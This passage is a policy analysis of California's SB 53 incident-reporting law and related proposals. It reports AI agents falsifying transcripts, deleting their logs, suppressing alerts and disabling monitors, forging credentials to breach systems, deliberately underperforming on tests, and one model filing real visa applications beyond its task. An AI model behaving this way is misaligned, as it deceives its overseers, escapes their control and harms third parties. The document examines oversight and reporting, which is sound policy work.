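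OpenAI had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework instead and had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Readers can match that rating to the highest cyber tier in the statutory framework, because the two definitions are almost identical, but they cannot do the same for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess as its own category. Loss of control is also the category in which OpenAI undertook to consider how well a model can deceive its monitors. Readers could not learn from the cards whether Astra had reached Tier 2 for evading detection, even though OpenAI's agents had practised falsifying their own transcripts two months earlier.

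OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident that it was complying and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The statutory framework gives it some defence, because OpenAI committed to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and did not expressly promise to publish them in system cards. It also calls the transparency report a separate document, although any such report would have to be public too.

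But OpenAI also says in the framework that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. If it did this for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the result. If it did not, it must explain why the assessment was inappropriate or impracticable for a model it had rated Critical for hacking. Either way, the September complaint looks stronger than the February one because it depends less on interpreting an unclear sentence.

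### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban extends beyond official documents, so it can cover a blog post or an interview, and probably a confidential summary to Cal OES.

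The ban also covers some statements that are literally true. A company might announce that its tests had found no deception when it had run only one easy test, or when its engineers had already found deleted logs in ordinary use. Readers would take the announcement as evidence that the model was honest, while the company would know that this evidence was weak or contradicted by its own records. The ban does not depend on the definition of a critical safety incident, so a developer that lawfully decides not to report the deleted logs must still be careful about how it describes its model's honesty. Companies also gain less from moving promises into a voluntary policy, because a company that falsely claims to follow such a policy may be misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

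Legislators added an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so an honest but careless claim is not protected. The exception applies only to statements. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably misread its own framework in February, its public claim of compliance would be lawful, but the exception would not excuse a failure to apply the safeguards.

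The ban could also encourage companies to say less. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader argued that the safest course for a company would be to avoid talking about catastrophic risk in interviews and posts. The author replied that large developers cannot stay silent, because they must publish frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. The objection still applies to everything else companies say, including the voluntarily published research that has taught the public much of what it knows about deception by AI models. The good-faith exception should protect most honest researchers, but a cautious legal department might still cut frank passages that the law does not require.

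In November, the California Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of close monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. The alleged conduct closely resembles what SB 53 prohibits, but the complaint's caption cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

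## Enforcement, whistleblowers and checks on unreported incidents

A developer that decides not to report an act of deception does not have to tell the state that it considered reporting it. Cal OES receives nothing, just as it would if the company's models had behaved honestly or its engineers had never looked for deception. This makes it hard to resolve the doubt Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan raised in August about whether any company was complying with SB 53. The state can punish a company for a missing report only if it learns of the incident some other way, such as from an employee or a victim.

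### Penalties for failing to report

SB 53's penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large frontier developer faces this penalty if it fails to report an incident, fails to publish or send a required document, breaks its own safety framework or makes a prohibited misleading statement. Only the Attorney General can sue, so a victim such as Hugging Face could not sue a developer under SB 53 over a missing report.

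Smaller frontier developers must report but face no penalty under SB 53 if they don't. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI large. On that count, xAI could have ignored the reporting duty without risking a fine under the act. That may have changed since, because the revenue test applies each year and includes affiliates' revenue.

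New York's penalties, which the state's Attorney General enforces, also apply only to large developers. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that failed to report the same two incidents in both states could owe up to $2 million in California and $4 million in New York.

One concealed incident can also involve several violations. Suppose the developer of the log-deleting coding agent doesn't report the deletions, although they qualify and its framework promises to report such incidents. Suppose it then announces that it has never caught a model deceiving it. It has arguably violated SB 53 three times and could owe up to $3 million. But the act does not set a daily penalty, so a report filed a year late probably counts as one violation, the same as one filed a day late.

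These penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million, the maximum penalty, about every 26 minutes, and the EU could fine a company of that size hundreds of times as much. If a company thought there was a one in ten chance that the state would discover a missing report, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000. Legislators cut the bill's maximum from $10 million to $1 million to address opposition, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of September 2025.

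The same analysis describes the bill as "very light-touch". One argument for modest penalties is that the deception clause is so unclear that an honest company could misjudge it, and a severe penalty for an honest mistake would be hard to justify. But the legislature could have addressed this by reserving the highest penalties for deliberate concealment.

### Powers to investigate

Cal OES is poorly equipped to look for missing reports. It has no express power to demand a developer's records and, according to the Institute for Law & AI, no clear powers to make companies change their behaviour. Its staff could compare a company's incident reports with the company's confidential summaries of internal-use risk and ask about any discrepancy, but the company could decline to answer.

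The Attorney General can issue investigative subpoenas under powers that predate SB 53, but needs a reason to open an investigation. Cal OES does not have to forward the reports it receives to the Attorney General.

New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to strengthen enforcement, for example by requiring each large developer to confirm every quarter that it knows of no unreported incidents. A company that stayed silent about a qualifying incident would then also have to make a false statement, which an executive might hesitate to sign.

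### What employees may report

A developer's employees are most likely to know about an unreported incident. SB 53 adds to California's general whistleblower law, which already protects employees who report violations of any law, so employees have two ways to report a problem.

| | Reporting a violation of law | Reporting a catastrophic danger |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any employee | "Covered" employees, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
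| What they may report | Any violation, including a failure to report an incident or a misleading statement about safety | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law |
| To whom | Any government or law enforcement agency; a superior; a colleague with authority to investigate | The Attorney General; a federal authority; a superior; a covered colleague with authority to investigate |
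| Required belief | Reasonable cause to believe the violation occurred | Reasonable cause to believe the danger exists |

An engineer who finds that the coding agent has been deleting its logs would usually do better to report a violation. She is protected if she has reasonable cause to believe that the deletions met the deception clause and that the company did not report them, even if she turns out to be wrong. The vagueness of the risk test may help her, because her view is hard to call unreasonable if competent lawyers could disagree about whether the deletions demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk.

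An employee may not know whether her company filed a report, because the state keeps reports confidential. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they file one, since employees might otherwise go to the Attorney General.

Reporting a catastrophic danger is more difficult because the engineer would have to be a covered employee with grounds to fear a specific danger that meets the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Deleted logs are a warning about the agent but may not point to any particular catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently be too small to report this way, whereas New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. It fears that employees will keep quiet because the danger is hard to calculate.

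It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. The definition might include most staff whose work relates to safety, or only a team that deals with catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI argues that it could extend to everyone in information security, but quotes a definition of critical safety incident that included property loss, which legislators later removed. The argument still holds without property loss, because security staff protect model weights whose theft could lead to injuries. But an engineer who came across the deletions while repairing unrelated software might not be covered under either reading.

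### Internal channels and remedies

Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response, and the Institute for Law & AI says the board must receive an update every quarter. Directors may therefore learn of an incident that managers chose not to report.

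The act requires the channel to be "reasonable" but does not define the term. A company could have its in-house lawyers run it, although their duty is to the company, not the employee. If only a dozen people can use the channel, managers may be able to guess who wrote a report, and the act does not explicitly stop them from trying. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone who reports a sincere but poorly founded suspicion could therefore lose their anonymity and have no claim under the act if the company fires them.

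An employee who suffers retaliation for a report can sue for damages and an injunction. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. The state can also fine the employer up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The Institute for Law & AI reasonably calls this meagre and expects employees' lawsuits to deter companies more.

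It also criticises the lack of any confidentiality requirement for reports to the Attorney General or Cal OES. That seems too sweeping, because an older law described in the California State Assembly's analysis requires the Attorney General to run a whistleblower hotline and keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. The protection may end after that review, though, and an employee could reasonably want to know what happens next before calling.

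From 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature an anonymised annual summary of reports from covered employees. Legislators could compare it with Cal OES's summary of incidents. If employees had reported several hidden incidents in a year when companies had reported none, legislators would have good reason to ask questions.

### Who is left out

Contractors have no protection under SB 53. An earlier version of the bill covered them, but legislators removed that coverage in the September 2025 amendments that also cut the penalties. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late changes for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

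Excluding contractors matters because frontier developers often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations. People whose job is to find deception may have less protection than a company's accountants. A contractor who works full time for one company could try to persuade a court that they are really an employee, but they would be risking a lot on an uncertain argument. Outside evaluation firms have no protection either, so a developer could stop hiring a firm that reported concerns to the state. The act also does not protect family members, although in many San Francisco Bay Area couples both partners work in AI.

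SB 53 does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even when danger is imminent. If any of the people who told Reuters about alleged resistance to a wider investigation at OpenAI worked for the company, they could not count on the act for protection.

The law's defenders reasonably point out that any employee can report a violation, so the narrow definition of a covered employee matters only when the company has broken no law. Limiting reports of catastrophic danger to people who work on such risks should also produce better-informed reports, which helps an Attorney General's office with little expertise in AI. The Institute for Law & AI credits SB 53 with letting employees, for the first time, report false statements about a company's safety framework to the authorities. But none of this justifies excluding contractors, who can be as well informed as employees and easier to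 dismiss.

### California's investigation of OpenAI

The largest state investigation of deceptive and uncontrolled AI behaviour began after Hugging Face and OpenAI had announced the July breach, not with a report under SB 53. In early August, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to keep all material relating to the breach. They suggested that the company might have violated state and federal law. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, shows that Pennsylvania was among them, although it has not adopted the deception clause. The demand was useful because investigators may need transcripts to prove deception, and SB 53's record-keeping rule covers only documents that companies publish.

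California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta had dealt with OpenAI on safety before, when he investigated its plan to restructure. In October 2025 he announced that he had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

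On 16 November the California Attorney General sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His office accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It says the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had engaged constructively with the state, had published detailed technical and independent reports, and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

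### The laws behind the lawsuit

The complaint's caption cites two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law concerns interference with rights that a community shares. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53.

SB 53 could still come into the case indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so a plaintiff can generally base a claim on the violation of another statute. The state already alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. That failure would violate SB 53 if one of those policies is the framework that the statute requires large developers to publish. OpenAI would probably reply that the state had confused internal policies with the statutory framework.

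Bonta may have preferred the older laws for practical reasons. A claim under SB 53 that OpenAI should have reported the breach would depend on the disputed risk test, and OpenAI could quote Cal OES's statement that the breach did not meet the threshold. SB 53's penalty section also provides only for money, while Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change how it develops and tests its models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is also asking for restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. At that rate, 400 proven violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, and a court might find that many if it counted each person OpenAI had misled.

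### What the case could reveal

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures use the same definition, OpenAI had not publicly disclosed more than 50 of them. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of the incidents, because a harmless incident can be reportable under the law only if it involves deception.

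Some of the incidents probably involved deception. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", which closely resembles the wording of the deception clause. It also refers to a disclosure in early October. Boone reports that OpenAI had found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

If agents did this during ordinary work, the case for a report would be stronger than it was for the July breach, because the evaluation exclusion would not apply and monitoring is one of the two things the clause protects. Suppressing an alert so that nobody sees it is probably a deceptive technique, but openly switching off a monitor may not be. The risk test would still be in dispute. The public cannot check whether OpenAI reported the discovery to Cal OES.

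During the lawsuit, the state can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which could establish when OpenAI discovered each incident, what the logs recorded, and whether anyone considered filing a report. This evidence would give the first detailed look at how a large developer applies the deception clause. But the parties usually exchange such material privately, and OpenAI could ask the court to seal sensitive filings. Its lawyers' advice on whether an incident was reportable would probably be privileged. A settlement could also end the case before much evidence became public.

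The case may also affect what other companies disclose voluntarily. Much of the state's material came from OpenAI's own reports, so a competitor might decide it is safer to publish less. Bonta could answer that he is suing OpenAI largely for what it withheld, and that a company gains little by staying silent if the state can obtain the same facts later by subpoena.

### Other ways incidents came to light

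Outside researchers, journalists, invited evaluators and the companies' victims all revealed incidents in 2026. Most of these groups are poorly placed to uncover deception that stays inside the company, such as an agent deleting its own logs.

| Check | What it revealed in 2026 | Could it reveal hidden log deletions? |
|---|---|---|
| A victim's own security | The attack on Hugging Face | No, because there is no outside victim |
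| Researchers searching the internet | OpenAI agents' posts on a German website | Only if the agents also left traces online |
| Journalists | The alleged resistance to a wider investigation at OpenAI | Yes, if an insider talks |
| Evaluators admitted by the company | Falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts | Yes, if the company shows them the right records |
| A state investigation | More than 80 losses of control | Yes, if the state has a reason to start and the company cooperates |

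Hugging Face's security team was the most important check in July because it exposed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. The California Attorney General's Office also alleges intrusions into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. Owners of such systems have strong reasons to look for intruders, but they may never learn that an AI agent was responsible or which company trained it. Even a victim that identifies the developer can't see whether the agent also deceived that developer.

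Journalists can learn about behaviour that leaves no trace outside the company, but only from a source who has seen the evidence and is willing to take a risk, and there may be no such person. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that organisations including METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. If an agent disables its monitor and no one reads the logs, employees have no evidence to leak or report.

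METR's investigation came closest to checking for the behaviour that the deception clause describes, because OpenAI let METR read transcripts that no victim or journalist could have obtained. SB 53 does not require developers to let outside investigators examine an incident, so a developer that wanted to conceal a model's deception could choose not to invite any.

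## Proposals for a wider reporting duty

SB 53 does not require developers to report most model deception that harms nobody. Between July and November 2026, several groups, including OpenAI, proposed widening the reporting duty. Their proposals differ mainly in what would trigger a report. A trigger based on harm to third parties can miss cases where a model deceives its developer entirely within the developer's own systems.

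### Reporting what would change outsiders' minds

Arnold and Llerena of LawAI propose that developers report the information most likely to change what the government or the public believes about AI risks. Their candidates are unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Either deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but so would some other events. For example, a developer would have to report the theft of a model even if nobody was hurt.

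An invented example shows why a harmless event can easily pass this test. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model tends to falsify its logs. If it does, its developer has a 50 per cent chance of catching and reporting this in a given year. If it doesn't, there is a 1 per cent chance that a malfunction produces a similar report. One report would raise the officials' estimate from 10 per cent to about 85 per cent. A second, independent report would raise it above 99 per cent, a much smaller change. Arnold and Llerena likewise expect some kinds of event to become less important to report once people understand them well.

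Under SB 53, a company can avoid reporting deception by arguing that it expected the model to deceive. That argument would fail under the proposed test, because outsiders did not share the company's expectation.

The test's weakness is that a company would have to guess what other people would find surprising, and a court would struggle to decide whether a wrong guess was unreasonable. It would probably work better as a guide for an agency listing reportable events than as a statutory definition. Arnold and Llerena seem to expect something similar, since they ask for narrow rulemaking powers to refine the duty over time.

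### Reporting threats to other companies

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. The amendment would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

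The monitoring requirement would add substantially to SB 53, which does not directly require developers to look for misbehaviour. The word "could" suggests that a failed attack on another company might count. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who mocked parts of OpenAI's post, welcomed this request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

The definition is narrow. Read literally, it would not cover an agent that shut down a hospital's booking system without exposing any data. It also would not cover an episode that Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic had told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. It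 bypassed no security controls.

For deception, the larger problem is that the definition covers only harm to third parties, and the agents that forged administrator credentials on 19 July were attacking OpenAI itself. The company did ask for stronger protections to stop models circumventing internal security controls, but a duty to protect systems would not require companies to report when those protections fail. Under its own proposal, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, which was already public, but not the takeover of part of its own research systems.

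### Reporting failures of control

Federal agencies have drafted a voluntary definition that avoids this problem. In October 2026 the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which covers incidents in training and evaluation. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Under the guidance, a "control incident" occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. It counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.

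This definition does not require proof that the model was deceptive or that the risk of a catastrophe has increased. It is also broader than SB 53's deception clause, which covers only deception of the developer, because it refers to the "operator". If a bank caught a frontier model falsifying records to evade the bank's monitoring, that could be a control incident.

The federal definition is narrower than the deception clause in one respect. It treats an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If a malicious user persuades a model to disguise its answers to get past the developer's misuse filter, the federal definition excludes the case, whereas the deception clause arguably includes it.

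The definition does not exclude behaviour during evaluations. If a model disables a dummy monitor in a test, a company could argue that the model compromised no real control, but the guidance does not settle the point. The guidance also does not define "significant", and NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores as future work. A legislature that copied the definition into a statute would need to resolve both issues.

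### California's November report and the Carnegie recommendations

Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state released on 18 November with advice from Newsom's panel of experts, recommends expanding incident reporting and cutting the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) mentions the expansion but doesn't list the events it would add. Because attacks by AI agents on governments, banks and companies prompted the report, a bill would presumably cover the Hugging Face breach, but it could much more easily omit deception inside a developer's own systems.

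The new deadline would reverse the order in which states learn of an incident. If a developer discovered on 1 March 2027 that an agent had been deleting its logs, and the deletions met the definition of a reportable incident, California would receive the report by 3 March, a day before New York and Illinois. The shorter deadline would not require developers to report incidents that fall outside that definition.

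Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law. It also reports that AVERI, a non-profit that works on outside auditing of AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

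The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), whose lead writer is Scott Singer, calls on California to ensure that it receives "sufficient information on serious incidents". It also treats the triage of that information as one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The paper's summary does not set out a new trigger for reporting.

Triage, or sorting reports by urgency, is hard with only the four items that SB 53 requires. Improving it would therefore require fuller reports, even if the list of reportable events stayed the same. Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie report, has since joined Cal OES, the agency that will have to triage incident reports.

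### The proposals applied to four cases

The table applies each proposal to two real events and two hypothetical ones. In the third case, an agent falsifies its logs during internal use and the developer notices before anything else goes wrong. In the fourth, a model deliberately does badly on a test of a dangerous ability. The entries are interpretations, and those for California and Carnegie are the least certain because neither summary defines the events to be reported.

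| Proposal | Hugging Face breach | Events of 19 July | Falsified logs, no harm | Deliberately poor test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawAI's information test | Yes | Yes | Yes, because deception is enough | Probably, because it reveals a hidden ability |
| OpenAI's amendment | Yes | Probably not, because the target was OpenAI | No | No |
| Federal control incident (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if significant | Disputed; depends on whether underperforming compromises oversight |
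| California's November report | Probably | Probably | Depends on the bill | Depends on the bill |
| Carnegie recommendations | Probably, as a serious incident | Probably, if "serious" includes damage to the developer's own systems | Unclear | Unclear |

Only LawAI's test and the federal definition clearly cover falsified logs that harmed nobody. A state could require reports of such cases without a new theory of risk by deleting the requirement that deception demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk, which would restore the July 2025 wording. Whether the poor test result must be reported would remain disputed, because a developer could still argue that a test is not a control.

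### Near misses and smaller models

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara published in September, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. How much deception this would cover depends on how a near miss is defined. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines it as an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. A developer applying this definition to falsified logs would have to consider what harm might have followed, much as it does under SB 53, although the harm would not have to be catastrophic. The federal guidance defines a near miss as an event that came close to being a control incident, so falsifying a log could itself be an incident, and a failed attempt could be a near miss.

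In the brief, Kara would also specify which data developers must preserve, and would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. A legal duty could set an investigation's scope according to how serious the event was, whereas METR had to accept limits agreed with OpenAI.

A wider list of incidents would still leave out most AI developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo responding to New York's law, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. But the deception clause would be difficult to extend to open models, because a developer that has published its weights may have no monitoring for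 the model to subvert. A definition based on the operator's controls would suit open models better.

### Arguments for a narrow duty

A narrow duty keeps trivial reports from burying important ones. In the earlier example, a company's monitor raises about 1,009 alerts a day, nine of them real. If every alert were reportable, the company would send the state more than 368,000 reports a year. This is a good reason to count only confirmed cases, which would reduce the total to about 3,300, but a weaker reason to require a death or a near-catastrophe before anyone files. Many records can also come from a single incident. The falsified transcripts that METR found, for example, would have needed only one report.

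Arnold and Llerena would handle the remaining volume with tiered reporting. A wide range of events would require only brief reports, while events in the narrow categories covered by today's laws would require more demanding ones. Companies could also combine routine cases. The company above might send a quarterly table of about 820 confirmed deceptions, sorted by method, with a separate report on any case its monitors had missed. But totals conceal patterns that officials would need to know about, such as one agent being responsible for 800 of the 820 cases.

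Another objection is that companies will test less if they must report what they find. Arnold and Llerena answer that a wider duty should come with minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies cannot avoid finding problems by skipping the assessments. They would also let companies anonymise and aggregate reports so that nobody suffers for uncovering a problem. These measures only partly answer the objection, because a company that tests beyond the minimum will still find more, and so have more to report, than its competitors. Legislators could keep the evaluation exclusion for immediate reports and require the test results in a periodic filing. European regulators already receive such results in Model Reports.

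METR and other evaluation organisations have argued that periodic filing saves time and avoids an incentive to rush assessments before a release. Arnold and Llerena think companies could report many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, on a relaxed timetable, with a short notice first and the details after they have dealt with the problem. That would be compatible with California's proposed 48-hour deadline, provided the first report could be brief and the second was compulsory.

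Filing every three months would be too slow on its own. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. A six-week period that begins at a random point in a 13-week reporting cycle has a 54 per cent chance of ending before the next filing. In that case, officials would learn about the model's behaviour inside the company only after the public knew that the model existed.

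The dispute over leaks is partly about lawsuits. A useful report sets out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Hoefer warns that the same facts would help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. Confidentiality rules reduce the danger from competitors and hackers, but they don't address this concern, because the state that receives the report may also take the company to court.

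GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report candidly and early. A narrow version could prevent the state from using the report as evidence while still letting it obtain the underlying logs by subpoena. A broad version, protecting a company from any penalty over an incident it had reported, would give companies more reason to report but could excuse reckless testing. Neither version should protect a company that reports an incident only after a journalist has asked about it.

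Some in the industry want more of this information to be shared voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes formal incident reporting from information sharing, in which a developer might informally brief officials about a new capability or early findings from its own testing. People may be more candid in a briefing than in a document that lawyers have reviewed. But as Arnold and Llerena observe, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. A duty that applied to everyone would reduce that disadvantage.

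The most serious objection in California is agency capacity, since sending Cal OES thousands of near-miss reports would add work without adding any power to follow them up. Arnold and Llerena similarly criticise the existing law because reporting takes companies effort but produces little benefit if the information stays in an agency with little authority. They want agencies to have investigative powers, expert staff and help from outside auditors. Rulemaking power would also let an agency stop collecting reports that are no longer useful. New York's new office already has some rulemaking power, so it is better placed than Cal OES to start with a broad duty and narrow it later.

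### What auditors would add

A broader definition would not help much if nobody checked whether companies were following it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Two recently signed laws partly address this problem. According to the Governor of California, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess the safety and risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an early version that had auditors enrol with the Government Operations Agency and applied its minimum standards to audits under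 any state statute.

These laws make it easier to find a qualified auditor but do not appear to require frontier developers to hire one. Newsom's office presents mandatory outside oversight as a new recommendation, and Illinois's audit requirement does not begin until 2028.

An auditor could be especially useful for the deception clause because it could examine a company's decisions not to report incidents to the state. Suppose a company considered 40 possible incidents in a year, reported none, and was wrong about four. An auditor that reviewed ten of the 40 at random would have about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. That is far better than waiting for a whistleblower, but it works only if the company recorded its decisions and gave the auditor the logs behind them. The auditor could not review an incident that nobody had noticed, but it could report that the company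 lacked the monitoring to detect one.

Auditors also have reasons to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories they hoped to work with again. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the November recommendations would have the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise, and consider assigning evaluations itself. Assigning evaluations is probably the most important change, since an auditor the company did not choose has less reason to please it.

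### Federal reporting, audits and pre-emption

Federal officials could create a broader reporting system than any state has. Hoefer recounts that in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process. If that process uses the definition of a control incident, federal officials would learn of falsified logs that California's law lets a company withhold. However, the definition comes from voluntary guidance, and it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the task force's demand.

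The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they know what to measure. They will still begin at least a year before Illinois's compulsory audits. An auditor checking internal controls might well find that a model had deceived its developer, but SB 53 puts the duty to report on the developer, not the auditor.

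President Trump's executive order against state AI laws and the House draft's three-year ban on many such laws could displace the state reporting duties. Congress had enacted no such ban when Newsom released his recommendations in November. He asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America.

OpenAI's position has changed over the same period. According to The Next Web, the company calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become the national standard. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and expects an opportunity early in 2027, when the new Congress arrives. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had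 been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

The effect of pre-emption on the deception clause would depend on what replaced the clause. If Congress made reporting control incidents compulsory, officials would learn more about deception than they do now, even if the states learned less. The House draft would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks, which is a different duty from reporting particular events. If Congress pre-empted state laws before the federal reporting process had any legal force, a developer that caught its model falsifying logs might not have to tell any American authority.
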